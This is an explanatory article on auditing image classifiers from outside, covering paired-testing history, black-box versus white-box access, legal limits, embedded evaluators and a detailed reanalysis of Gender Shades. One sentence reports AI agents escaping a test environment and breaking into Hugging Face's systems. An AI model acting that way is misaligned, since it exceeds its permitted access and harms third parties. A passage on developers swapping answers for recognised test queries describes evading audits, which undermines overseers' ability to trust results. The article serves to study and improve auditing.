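# Auditing image classifiers from outside: methods, aims and limits in research and art

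## What an outside audit of an image classifier is

An image classifier is a computer system that assigns one or more labels to a picture, usually with a score for each. Passport offices use classifiers to check photographs, and online platforms use them to sort what people upload. An outside audit is a systematic test of a classifier by people who neither built it nor run it. These auditors usually have only black-box access, which means they can submit pictures and see the labels but cannot inspect the system's internals or the pictures used to train it.

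Researchers, journalists and artists have audited image classifiers from outside. They took the basic method from social scientists, who have long sent matched pairs of people to landlords and employers to see whether race changes the answer. Some of the artists also draw on Philip Agre, an AI researcher who argued in the 1990s that people who build technical systems should question the assumptions they build in.

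### How a classifier arrives at a label

The builders begin by fixing a category list, which is the set of labels the system can choose from, and by collecting pictures that people have already labeled. The artist and engineer Marc Böhlen (2021), in *Classification, Slippage, Failure and Discovery*, describes the training that follows. A program feeds a picture to a neural network, a large mesh of adjustable numbers called weights, and the network produces a score for every label on the list. An error function measures the distance between those scores and the desired ones (high for the right label, low for the others). For each weight, the program computes how the error would change if that weight went up slightly, and then moves the weight a small step in whichever direction lowers the error. With E for the error, w for a weight and η for the size of the step, the rule is:

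w ← w − η · ∂E/∂w

The program repeats this over the whole collection until the average error stops falling. Nobody writes a rule for what bamboo looks like, and the finished weights contain no readable description of it.

In the most common design the scores across the list add up to one, so a picture of something nobody planned for still gets a label. People tend to read the winning score, the confidence score, as the chance that the label is right. It shows only how strongly the network favors that label over the rest, and it can be very high on a mistake: in one of Böhlen's own tests, a photograph of canned goods came back as "beverages" with a score of 0.9999. (Calling that a mistake already assumes a reference label, the answer that the tester treats as correct.)

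A company that wants a classifier doesn't have to build the network itself. Microsoft's *What is Custom Vision?* describes a service that trains a classifier on pictures customers upload, with labels they choose, and fifty pictures per label is a reasonable start. Microsoft says the service calculates its accuracy on the same images it trained on. That figure is weak evidence of how well the classifier will handle pictures from elsewhere, which is one good reason for someone else to test it.

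Microsoft will support Custom Vision only until September 2028. Customers can move to another service for conventional training, or to generative models that they steer with written instructions. Microsoft also suggests that users of an older image-analysis product switch to OpenAI's GPT models or to SigLIP, a Google model that matches pictures to text without special training for each task. Much everyday classification is moving to general models that accept pictures and text together.

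Such a model answers in free text, so its categories are fixed only to the extent that it follows the prompt. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested five of these models on ImageNet, a standard benchmark with a thousand categories. They gave each model the full list and instructed it to pick one entry, but the models sometimes returned a label that was not on the list. Earlier researchers had marked those answers wrong, while Kisel and colleagues matched each one to the listed label closest in meaning. For one model, LLaVA-OneVision, that change alone raised accuracy on the same pictures from 43 to 53 percent. Accuracy on those pictures reached 62 percent when they dropped the list, let the model describe each picture freely and matched its answer to a label afterwards.

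The choice of reference labels mattered too. GPT-4o trailed the best conventional classifier by about 14 percentage points when scored against ImageNet's original labels, and by about 8 when scored against labels the team carefully redid. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the gap is probably out of date, but any auditor of a general model still has to make these choices, and making them badly can shift the result.

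### From paired testers to algorithm audits

In the social sciences, an audit study is a field experiment. Gaddis (2017), in *An Introduction to Audit Studies in the Social Sciences*, recommends it chiefly for studying discrimination, because survey respondents tend to give the respectable answer rather than the true one. Researchers therefore observe what people do instead of surveying them.

Accounts of where this began differ. The paper that applied the idea to algorithms credits economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) in the 1970s, which is too late. Oh and Yinger (2015), in *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?*, date the first paired tests in housing to the 1950s, when scholars worked with community groups. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, trace the practice to civic organizations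 in the 1940s that had no civil rights statute to enforce. Those groups could only gather evidence and try to persuade, and some of them went over the results with the businesses they had tested. Most outside auditors of classifiers today can likewise do little more than gather evidence and try to persuade.

HUD used the method on a larger scale in the spring of 1977, when about 300 Black and 300 white testers inquired about advertised homes in 40 metropolitan areas. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in American Housing Markets* (Wienk, Reid and colleagues, 1979) describes the procedure in detail. Supervisors matched each pair by sex, age, appearance, income and family size. In the rental tests, the Black tester went in first, and the white tester followed within the hour with the same request. Each then drove out of the agent's sight and filled in a 37-question form without consulting the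 other. From 3,264 tests, the researchers estimated discrimination in the availability of housing at 27 percent for rentals and 15 percent for sales. At the rental rate, a Black renter who visits four agents has a 72 percent chance of encountering discrimination at least once (1 − 0.73⁴).

A single visit could not have shown this. When telling testers whether an apartment was available, agents favored the white tester in 30 percent of pairs, favored the Black tester in 11 percent, and treated the two alike in the rest. Some of these differences were due to chance, such as when an apartment was rented between the two visits. The evidence is the difference between the two percentages, which takes many visits to measure. For this reason, HUD warned readers against relying on its figures for single cities. In one area the estimate was 30 percent, but the true value could have been anywhere from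 3 to 57 percent. An auditor who sends a classifier forty photographs of one group also gets an imprecise estimate.

Matched people also never match completely. Researchers cannot assign race at random, as HUD's *Paired Testing and the Housing Discrimination Studies* (2014) acknowledges, so an unnoticed difference between two testers might explain a result. Paper applications remove that doubt, because a researcher can put a white-sounding or a Black-sounding name on the same résumé. In the best-known case, which Vecchione and colleagues recount, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with four résumés each and found a gap of about 50 percent in callbacks between white and Black applicants. Paper applications give researchers more control but cover less of the hiring process. In one review of more than 100 audit studies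 of hiring, only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer. A test of a classifier also stops early, at the label, and does not show what a passport clerk or a content moderator does with it next.

In *Auditing Algorithms* (2014), Christian Sandvig, Kevin Hamilton, Karrie Karahalios and Cedric Langbort proposed applying the audit method to software, mainly internet platforms such as search engines and recommendation systems. They sketched five designs, ranging from reading the code to paying people to act as users. They did not expect much from reading code, because a harmful pattern may appear only when the code processes particular data, and no programmer labels illegal discrimination as such in the code. The argument is stronger for a trained classifier, whose behavior depends on weights that no programmer wrote.

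Sandvig and colleagues started from the audit study, which differs from a financial audit, although they allowed that some of their own designs also drew on the accountant's sense of the word. An accountant checks a company's books against agreed standards, with the company's knowledge. In an audit study, the target does not know it is being tested, and the auditor produces new evidence by experiment, ideally with random assignment, to isolate a cause. Sandvig and colleagues pointed out that algorithms had no equivalent of an accounting standard, so a finding might only start an argument about how a system should behave. They also noted that HUD's housing tests were meant to measure how common discrimination was, not to investigate any one landlord, whereas an algorithm audit names a company, which can be expected to fight back.

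A system that seems to work is still worth testing, because an algorithm can satisfy its users while harming others. For example, SABRE, the reservation system of American Airlines, cut the time to book a flight from as much as three hours to a few minutes. It also favored American's own flights in its listings, which hurt rival airlines because travel agents tended to take whatever came first. The airline's president told Congress that this advantage was the reason for building the system.

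The harm may also be legal. In 2012 some YouTube users found that they could draw viewers by attaching videos with suggestive thumbnails to popular clips as "responses". The recommender worked as its designers intended, and plenty of people clicked. Sandvig and colleagues worried that YouTube was in effect showing pictures of women's breasts to people interested in politics, and that this might discourage them from taking part in politics, though they admitted that nobody had studied whether it did. They were on firmer ground in arguing that one odd recommendation proves nothing and that only systematic testing could show a pattern.

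*The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (2023) notes that US courts had accepted the classic studies, including their lies to landlords. But Sandvig and colleagues feared that the same deception by computer would violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law. They asked for "regulation toward auditability", meaning exceptions for testing in the public interest, as well as money and institutions to do it regularly.

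The term has since broadened. In *Auditing Algorithms*, Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021) define an algorithm audit as repeatedly querying a system and drawing conclusions from its output about how it works and what effects it may have. This does not require an experiment in the strict sense. Vecchione and colleagues complain, with some justification, that people now call almost any empirical study of an algorithm an audit.

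### Critical technical practice

The other tradition came out of a dispute within AI research. Philip Agre earned his doctorate at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1988 and later left the field for the social sciences. In *Toward a Critical Technical Practice*, Agre (1997) looks back on the years he spent trying to reform AI from within.

Agre's main complaint was about AI's vocabulary. In a program, a plan was a stored structure that the machine executes step by step, but when researchers described people, "planning" covered any behavior with some order to it. They moved between the two meanings without noticing, so when Agre doubted that people get through a morning by executing plans, his colleagues thought he was denying that human behavior has any order at all. He did not accuse them of deceit. The vagueness made their methods look widely applicable, and it also left them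 hardly able to imagine a different approach.

There was also no place in the field to say so. Agre writes that the only criticism researchers accepted was a rival program that did better on the same problem. He thought this standard was almost impossible to meet, because critics had to express their disagreement in the terms they were disputing, and colleagues would then redescribe whatever the critics built in the old vocabulary and say it was nothing new.

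Pengi, a program written mostly by Agre's fellow student David Chapman, played a video game about a penguin by improvising from moment to moment. Some years later, Agre realized that the program represented its world as seen from directly overhead, as if from an infinite distance, and so relied on one of the assumptions he and Chapman had set out to escape.

After that, Agre stopped believing in clean breaks. He asked builders for something more modest but much more laborious. They should treat a stubborn technical difficulty as a possible symptom of confusion in the field's ideas. If they suspect a mistaken assumption, they should work out what trouble it ought to cause in practice and look for it. If they find none, they should check whether loose wording or the design of the experiment is hiding it. Then they revise the idea, build again and run into a more instructive difficulty. People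 doing this would have to belong to two professions at once, and Agre expected them to be uncomfortable in both. He described his aim in his book of the same year, *Computation and Human Experience*, writing, "My project is both critical and constructive."

Agre was writing for insiders, whereas an outside auditor sees only the mistakes of someone else's system, through labels and scores. Artists have come closer to the insider's position by building systems themselves. In *Michael Mateas responds*, Mateas presents his blend of AI research and art as a critical technical practice. One of his examples is *Office Plant #1*, a sculpture he made with Böhlen that moves in response to incoming email.

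In 2021 Böhlen suggested that it might be time to update Agre's approach for AI that is everywhere, runs on large platforms and depends on enormous amounts of data. The new version would be less introspective and would involve people besides the programmer. There is a good case for this change. Agre could find Pengi's hidden assumption by studying how he and Chapman had designed the program, but with a supervised classifier, much of what needs questioning is in the training pictures and the category list. Böhlen observes that the data often turn out to be inadequate only after the system is in use, even though the algorithm works as specified.

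Böhlen is wary of audits, though. He thinks an audit presupposes that something is wrong, and also what kind of wrong to look for. The housing studies count against the first point, because they show that an audit can fail to find the problem it looks for. HUD's researchers counted the cases that favored minority testers as well as those that favored white ones, and HUD reports that in the 2012 national study, the differences between white and Hispanic home buyers in the number of homes agents mentioned and showed were not statistically significant. Böhlen's second point is stronger. Testers in 1977 could write down experiences that the rental form did not cover, but the researchers built their measures of discrimination from its 37 prepared questions.

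### Bias, slippage and unreliability

What to ask about a classifier depends on which fault the auditor has in mind, and people often run three of them together.

Bias here means that errors or labels differ by group. The standard example is *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which found that commercial systems misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. Vecchione and colleagues distinguish this from the discrimination measured in a housing test. A researcher can make two résumés identical except for the name, but photographs of different people differ in lighting, pose and camera as well as in skin. A gap in error rates therefore shows which group is misclassified more often but doesn't identify the cause.

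Böhlen uses the word "slippage" for the gap between fixed categories and the pictures and settings they do not fit. When Kisel and colleagues had people relabel 31,250 ImageNet pictures, the annotators found 1,345 that fit none of the thousand categories. An ordinary accuracy score cannot measure this mismatch because it needs a correct label to compare each answer with. Even the team's own scoring rule counts any answer a model gives for those 1,345 pictures as correct. Someone has to look at the pictures and check whether any category fits them.

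A classifier is unreliable when its answers change across settings, close variants of a picture, or repeated runs. Kisel and colleagues found that the accuracy of general models changed with the number and order of pictures submitted together, though neither affects what a picture shows. An auditor can detect this only by repeating the test under changed conditions.

One incident can raise all three suspicions. In 2016 a man of Asian descent applied for a passport, and the software rejected his photograph because it classed his open eyes as closed. Böhlen presents the case as slippage, in which a category developed in the laboratory is applied to a face its designers had not allowed for. It may equally be bias, but establishing that would require rejection rates for many applicants from several groups. If a second photograph of the same man, taken a minute later, had been accepted, unreliability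 would be the first thing to suspect.

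## Choosing the question, the system and the access

Before submitting any pictures, an auditor has to decide what claim to test, which system to test it on, how to access that system, and whether that access is enough to settle the claim. Eticas Foundation's *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* sets out a longer version of this sequence for people who audit without the developer's cooperation, and sensibly allows the order to change. Someone who discovers that a vendor sells cheap access to its classifier, for example, may well start with that system and look for a question afterwards.

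### A claim that could turn out false

Eticas tells auditors to pose a "verifiable proposition". "The passport software is biased" is too vague, because it doesn't specify the groups, the kind of error or the size of the difference. A better version is that the software's rejection rates for valid photographs of East Asian and white applicants differ by at most two percentage points, which an auditor could disprove by counting rejections.

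Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, write requirements of this kind as a statistical test. For a gap between two groups, the quantity to check is:

g = | P(rejected | group 1) − P(rejected | group 2) | − η

Here P(rejected | group 1) is the share of group 1's photographs the software rejects, and η is the largest gap the rule allows, which is 0.02 in the passport example. The software complies if g is zero or less.

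The auditor also has to choose a starting presumption. An auditor who presumes that the software complies must gather enough evidence to overturn that presumption, so the company benefits from handing over as little as possible. If the auditor presumes that the software doesn't comply, the company has to prove that it does. Cen and Alur criticize New York City's law on automated hiring tools because the city requires "statistically significant" bias audits without specifying which presumption applies, even though a significance test can reject a presumption but can't confirm it.

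Outside auditors cannot make a company prove anything, so they usually have to presume that its claim holds. Failing to refute the claim is therefore rather weak evidence for it. Suppose a vendor says that its classifier mislabels at most 5 percent of pictures of a certain kind, and an auditor submits 100 of them. If the true rate is 5 percent, the auditor will see ten or more errors only about 3 percent of the time, so ten errors are good evidence against the claim. But if the true rate is 8 percent, the auditor has only a 28 percent chance of seeing that many, so the test would usually fail to refute the false claim.

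The claim an audit tests can come from the company. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that is supposed to keep a required accuracy when images contain a specified kind of noise. The auditor adds that noise to test images and measures the accuracy. The claim can also come from a gap in earlier research. When Eticas studied facial recognition in insurance, it found existing evidence of bias against women and people of color, but nobody had tested the technology on people with physically visible disabilities.

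Slippage is hard to put in this format, because the complaint is that no label on the category list is right. An auditor can still write a claim that could turn out to be false, for example that at least 95 percent of the pictures from a particular clinic fit some category on the list.

A precise claim also fixes in advance what kind of fault the auditor will find, a drawback Böhlen pointed to. One remedy is to look through a few hundred outputs with no hypothesis, write a claim about whatever seems odd, and then test it on new pictures, since the ones that suggested the claim are bound to support it.

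### The object of the test

An auditor can test a product in use, a public dataset, a model with publicly downloadable weights, or a classifier the auditor trains, and each kind of test supports quite different conclusions.

| Object | What a finding can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed product | How this version labeled these pictures on these dates | Why it did so, and what the next version will do |
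| Public dataset | What the pictures show and how people labeled them | How any classifier trained on them behaves |
| Downloadable weights | How this exact model behaves, in a test that others can repeat | How a product behaves after a company retrains the model or adds filters |
| Classifier the auditor trains | What a change in the pictures or categories does to the result | Whether any vendor's product has the same fault |

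Cen and Alur explain that examining a dataset cannot replace examining a product, because the same training data can yield many models that differ in accuracy and fairness, depending on the design of the network, the training settings and other choices. The same reasoning applies to a classifier that the auditor trains. If an auditor trains a network on a public collection of faces and it misjudges darker-skinned women, the result shows that such a collection can produce the fault, but a vendor can fairly answer that it used other pictures.

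Auditors can also train classifiers themselves to check their own methods. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers to have different gaps between two groups. They could then compare an auditor's estimate with the true gap, which nobody can do with a commercial product.

### Six audit designs

Some of the five designs that Sandvig and colleagues sketched suit image classifiers much better than others.

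Code audits suit image classifiers least. Reddit published most of its ranking code, but expert programmers disagreed in public about what one part of it did. Investigators ended up feeding data into the code and observing the results. The equivalent for an image classifier is to download the weights and run pictures through them.

In a noninvasive user audit, researchers ask people about their normal use of a system, or collect records that people agree to share. Passport applicants, for example, could report rejected photographs. Such reports are useful for identifying possible problems but are a poor way to measure them, because people forget, those who had trouble are probably more likely to reply, and the researchers have no control over the pictures.

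A scraping audit uses a script that sends a platform repeated requests and records the responses. A journalist at *The Atlantic* counted 76,897 film genres at Netflix by requesting one web address after another. The method works for a photo site that shows automatic tags beside its pictures, but the auditor can study only the pictures already on the site.

Sandvig and colleagues classed requests through an API, an interface through which one program uses another, as scraping. For image classifiers, the API audit should count as a separate design. Sandvig and colleagues warned that it is hard to infer causes from scraping because the researcher manipulates nothing. Through a classifier's API, however, the auditor chooses every picture and can run an experiment, such as submitting the same photograph twice with only the brightness changed. A script can repeat this thousands of times. The main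 weakness is that a passport office may use a different version of the classifier from the one behind the public API, or may set a stricter threshold for rejecting a photograph.

Some classifiers run inside a platform and have no API. To test one that removes forbidden pictures, an auditor might need a sock puppet audit, in which programs pose as users. The fake accounts would upload matched pictures, and the auditor would record which ones the platform removes. Eticas warns that a platform may flag such accounts as suspicious. The platform might then remove pictures more because of the account than because of their content.

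A crowdsourced audit replaces the programs with paid or volunteer testers. Sandvig and colleagues considered it the most promising of their five designs, partly because hiring a person to act like a program seemed legally safer than using a program that acts like a person, though they admitted this sounds absurd. A better reason for using it with image classifiers is that some systems need a live face in front of a camera. Eticas describes a similar method, the experimental user audit, in which recruited people use the system under conditions the auditor sets. The foundation recommends it for computer vision and used it in its insurance audit. People with the relevant characteristics are hard to recruit, so these audits tend to be small.

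An API audit is usually the best choice for a classifier that anyone can buy access to, because the auditor can control the pictures and submit enough of them to measure a modest difference.

### What queries alone miss

Most of these designs give only black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares it with fuller kinds of access. White-box access lets the auditor read the weights, follow the calculation inside the network and retrain it. Grey-box access is anything between black-box and white-box, such as being able to see some of the network's internal numbers. Outside-the-box access gives the auditor documents, training data, code and the company's own test results.

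Their main argument is that there are far too many possible inputs to try, so auditors test the ones they happen to think of and miss unusual failures. An auditor who has the weights can search for failures directly. The calculation that adjusts the weights in training can also show how the error changes with each pixel, and the auditor can then nudge every pixel in whichever direction makes the error larger. In one simple version, with x for the picture, E for the error and ε for a change too small for a person to notice, the step is:

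x ← x + ε · sign(∂E/∂x)

The altered picture looks the same to a person, but the classifier may give it a different label. Without the weights, an auditor has to use a great many queries to estimate how changes to the pixels affect the classifier's output, or make the altered picture using another model and hope that it also fools the target.

Queries also test the system as a whole. If passport software rejects more photographs from one group, the fault might be in the classifier or in an earlier step that finds and crops the face, and the final answer alone may not show which. Casper and colleagues add that a company that knows the test cases can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

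Casper and colleagues also argue that no finite set of queries can guarantee that a failure will never occur, whereas examining a system's internals might offer some assurance. Their example is a chatbot that may pander to its users' politics. If a classifier trained on the chatbot's internal signals cannot tell conservative users from liberal ones, the chatbot is probably not adapting to their politics. However, a crude classifier might miss a signal that is there, and they acknowledge that the methods are imperfect.

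Cen and Alur, who cite that paper, defend output-only evidence because queries show what the finished system does, whereas the same training data, training procedures and network design could produce many different systems. They conclude that auditors should have black-box access at minimum, and sometimes more. This is a good argument against relying on documents and data alone, but it doesn't favor queries over weights, because an auditor with the weights is also studying the finished system. The reasons to prefer queries are practical: the company exposes fewer secrets, the same test works on different classifiers, and the auditor needs less money and expertise. Cen and Alur grant that queries cannot show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

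Cen and Alur agree with Casper's team more than the title of Casper's paper suggests, but the two teams differ on whether an auditor can trust the system's answers. Cen and Alur wrote that the results of black-box audits are "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behavior in practice, but also listed manipulation as a problem for future work. Two years later, Cen worked with Goyal and Ho on experiments that quantified the problem.

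One experiment simulated a developer who answers a query with the classifier's output for a different input, chosen so that the predicted class flips but the strength of the prediction looks normal. It tested whether small networks could learn to spot the swap, scoring them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With predictions alone, the detectors stayed at about 0.5 however many queries they had. Access to the classifier's raw score raised the detectors' score by 0.08 on average. The internal layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05.

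The result for group gaps was the reverse. When the task was to estimate the difference in average predictions between two groups, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, as long as the estimating network was reasonably large. More access to the classifier's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is calculated entirely from outputs, so the outputs already contain what the auditor needs. These classifiers worked on five numbers per case rather than pictures, so the exact figures will not carry over. The explanation should still hold, which suggests that an auditor measuring a gap between groups should run more pictures through the classifier before asking for its weights.

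A company can swap answers only for queries that it recognizes as a test. An outside auditor can make swapping much harder by using an ordinary customer's account or by comparing answers from two unrelated accounts. Goyal and colleagues did not test this defense.

### Terms of service and the law

Many online services forbid automated collection in their terms of service, and the terms can change during a study. TikTok allowed scraping for non-commercial purposes in 2021 and had banned it for any purpose by the end of 2022.

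In the United States, Sandvig and colleagues had reason to fear the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. They cited Andrew Auernheimer, who was sentenced to three and a half years in prison for sending requests to AT&T's public website. An appeals court threw out his conviction in April 2014 because prosecutors had tried him in the wrong state. Sandvig later joined a lawsuit challenging the Act. After about four years, in March 2020, a federal court ruled that researchers do not commit a crime under the Act by creating fictitious accounts to test employment sites for discrimination, even if the sites' terms forbid such accounts. The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in 2021, holding in *Van Buren v. United States* that people entitled to get information from a computer do not break this law just because they have an improper purpose.

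Prosecution is therefore a smaller worry than it was in 2014, especially for an auditor who pays for API access. But a company can still sue for breach of contract or close the auditor's account, and the threat of a lawsuit may be enough to stop an audit. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit in Berlin, ended a study of Instagram after threats of legal action. Sandvig has argued that the 2020 ruling is too narrow and that researchers need an explicit right to audit, since they may be unable to afford even a lawsuit they would win. Doctoral students and independent artists may lack the legal support that tenured professors can often get from their universities.

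Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must let qualifying researchers study publicly accessible data. Since October 2025, researchers vetted by national authorities can also request internal data if they are studying risks to society as a whole. These rules could help someone who wants to know how a large social network moderates pictures, but they do not cover photo-checking software that a small vendor sells to passport offices.

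Other proposals would protect auditors through a safe harbor, a promise that people who follow certain rules will not be punished for testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends one that covers account suspensions as well as lawsuits. Researchers would have to disclose problems responsibly and could not misuse sensitive information. Protection from suspension matters a great deal for API audits, because an auditor who loses an account may be unable to repeat the test after the vendor announces a fix. Companies could act without waiting for a law by publishing permission to test and promising not to retaliate. However, the proposal is about the leading AI companies, and many vendors of image classifiers are much smaller.

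### Testing a company without its consent

Even where covert testing is legal, an auditor has to decide whether it is right. The housing and hiring studies broke ordinary rules of research ethics. Landlords and employers did not consent, researchers lied to them and wasted their time, and many published studies do not mention telling them afterwards. Sandvig and colleagues defend the practice by citing the Belmont Report, the basic statement of research ethics in the United States, whose principles include weighing risks against benefits.

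That defense works only if the question is important. In 2001 a professor at Columbia's business school who wanted to study customer service wrote to New York restaurants, falsely claiming that he had gotten food poisoning there. His dean called it "an egregious error in judgment", and the owners of two dozen restaurants sued.

An API audit burdens its target much less than a housing audit, which takes up landlords' time. A company that sells classifications loses almost nothing when an auditor pays for a few thousand of them. Sandvig and colleagues thought it was misguided for the law to protect computer time more closely than it had ever protected landlords' time. A company's consent is also a poor test of whether an audit is acceptable, since the companies with the most to hide would be the most likely to refuse.

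The harder cases involve people outside the company. If fake accounts upload borderline pictures to a social network, a human moderator may have to look at them. False data might also distort the service for real users, and Sandvig and colleagues left open how much of it a platform can handle. The people in the test photographs have interests too. An auditor can limit the harm by working out beforehand how many uploads the claim needs and stopping there. University ethics boards often say that such studies are outside their remit, so the researcher may have to make this judgment alone.

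### Auditors the company invites

A company can avoid most of these legal and ethical problems by inviting auditors in. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. The company's announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), explains that Anthropic cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it wants outsiders to examine the material and share their conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). It can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

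OpenAI followed in November with a pilot program for four organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes it as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he would grant.

The nonprofit lab Transluce published the terms of its access to OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff get six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for further access and can ask for redactions before publication. Transluce may publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI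 refused, so readers will know what the team could not examine. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months and also secured the right to explain its limits publicly.

The terms of access can be strict, as they were in an inquiry at OpenAI. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved.

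*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) makes the best case for accepting an invitation anyway. It argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The argument is weaker for an image classifier on sale, because the errors that affect the public come from the finished product, where outsiders can measure them. It still applies to finding the causes of those errors, which may lie in training pictures that only the company can see.

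Uninvited auditors choose their own questions, test without warning and publish without the company's approval, but they give up most of the evidence about why a system fails. An auditor who wants both independence and that evidence might first measure a fault from outside and then ask for access to explain it, since a published error rate is harder for a company to dismiss than a general request for access. At present, the choice between independence and access hardly arises for image classifiers. OpenAI's program covers alignment, safeguards and monitoring, and METR is assessing the risks of Anthropic's most advanced models, but neither company has announced an assessment of how its models label pictures of people.

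## Measuring error rates across groups of people

A subgroup error rate is the share of one group's pictures that a classifier labels wrongly. To measure it, an outside auditor needs enough pictures from each group and a reference label for every picture. Collecting the pictures and deciding on the labels takes most of the effort.

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial products that guess whether a face belongs to a man or a woman. They ran the tests in 2017 and the vendors later updated their products, so the error rates are out of date. The audit is still the best one to learn from, because it involved nearly every decision that such a test requires and the paper includes enough numbers for readers to check the work.

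### A test set of parliamentarians

Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab, who has also made artworks about these failures, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, first examined the face datasets that other researchers were using. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark of 500 public figures, about 80 percent of the people had lighter skin. In Adience, a benchmark for gender classification, the share was 86 percent. IJB-A included only about 22 darker-skinned women, too few to measure an error rate for them unless it was very high.

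They therefore built their own collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments have unusually many women, and the populations of the three African and three Nordic countries are toward the dark and light ends of the range of human skin color. The members' identities are also public, and their governments post the portraits under permissive licenses.

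Each portrait needed reference labels for gender and skin type. Three annotators, including Buolamwini and Gebru, labelled gender from the member's name, title and appearance. A surgical dermatologist made the final decision on skin type, using the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I, the lightest, to type VI. Buolamwini and Gebru then grouped types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker, so that an error of one type would usually leave a portrait in the same group. Their percentages imply about 271 darker-skinned women, 318 darker-skinned men, 296 lighter-skinned women and 385 lighter-skinned men.

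They chose products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Earlier research had found that face recognition systems from Asia and from the West each tended to do better on their own populations, and they wanted to see whether this held for gender classification. The error rates, in percent, were:

| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | All faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
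| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

Splitting the results by gender alone or by skin tone alone would have hidden how much higher the error rate was for darker-skinned women. Microsoft's product misclassified 10.7 percent of women and 12.9 percent of darker-skinned people, but 20.8 percent of darker-skinned women.

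The overall figure hides even more, because it depends on who is in the test set. It is an average of the group error rates, weighted by each group's share of the faces. For Microsoft:

0.213 × 20.8 + 0.250 × 6.0 + 0.233 × 1.7 + 0.303 × 0.0 ≈ 6.3

IJB-A has a different mix: 4.4 percent darker-skinned women, 16.0 percent darker-skinned men, 20.2 percent lighter-skinned women and 59.4 percent lighter-skinned men. If Microsoft's error rate for each group stayed the same, its overall error on that mix would be about 2.2 percent, so the company could have advertised nearly 98 percent accuracy without improving the product.

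### Whether the photographs were to blame

In this test set, skin type and country overlap almost completely. About 97 percent of the Nordic members had lighter skin, and all of the Rwandan and Senegalese members had darker skin. The Nordic portraits also tended to have higher resolution and vary less in pose, so worse photographs, rather than darker skin, might have caused the classifiers' errors.

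Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by analyzing the South African portraits separately. These showed 346 darker-skinned and 91 lighter-skinned people, at a resolution comparable to that of the European portraits and with the most consistent lighting and pose of any country. The pattern persisted in this subset, where Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8 percent of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. Face++ misclassified 36.0 percent of these women and IBM 33.1 percent, but neither had an error rate above 5.7 percent for any other group.

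This is a good check, and other auditors should copy it. It tests whether the gap remains in a part of the test set where the suspected nuisance is roughly constant. The result makes photographic quality an unlikely explanation for most of the difference, but it doesn't prove that skin color itself causes the classifiers' errors. As Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledge, darker skin may be correlated with face shapes, or with ways of presenting gender, that were rare in the training pictures.

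### Recall, precision and two swapped headings

Recall and precision are two measures of how often a classifier is right about women. Recall is the share of women in the test set whom the classifier labels as women. Precision is the share of faces it labels as women that actually belong to women.

recall = women labeled female ÷ all women

precision = women labeled female ÷ all faces labeled female

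In their main results, Buolamwini and Gebru called precision "positive predictive value" (PPV) and recall "true positive rate" (TPR), and they defined the error rate as 1 − PPV. Read literally, IBM's 34.7 percent error rate would mean that about a third of the darker faces IBM labeled female belonged to men. People who quote the audit instead mean that IBM labeled about a third of darker-skinned women as men.

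The published percentages settle which reading is right. The test set had about 567 women and 703 men, and Microsoft's "PPV" is 89.3 percent for women and 97.4 percent for men. Suppose that these are really recall. Then Microsoft correctly labeled 89.3 percent of the women as female and wrongly labeled 2.6 percent of the men as female, so its precision for women is:

(0.893 × 567) ÷ (0.893 × 567 + 0.026 × 703) ≈ 0.965

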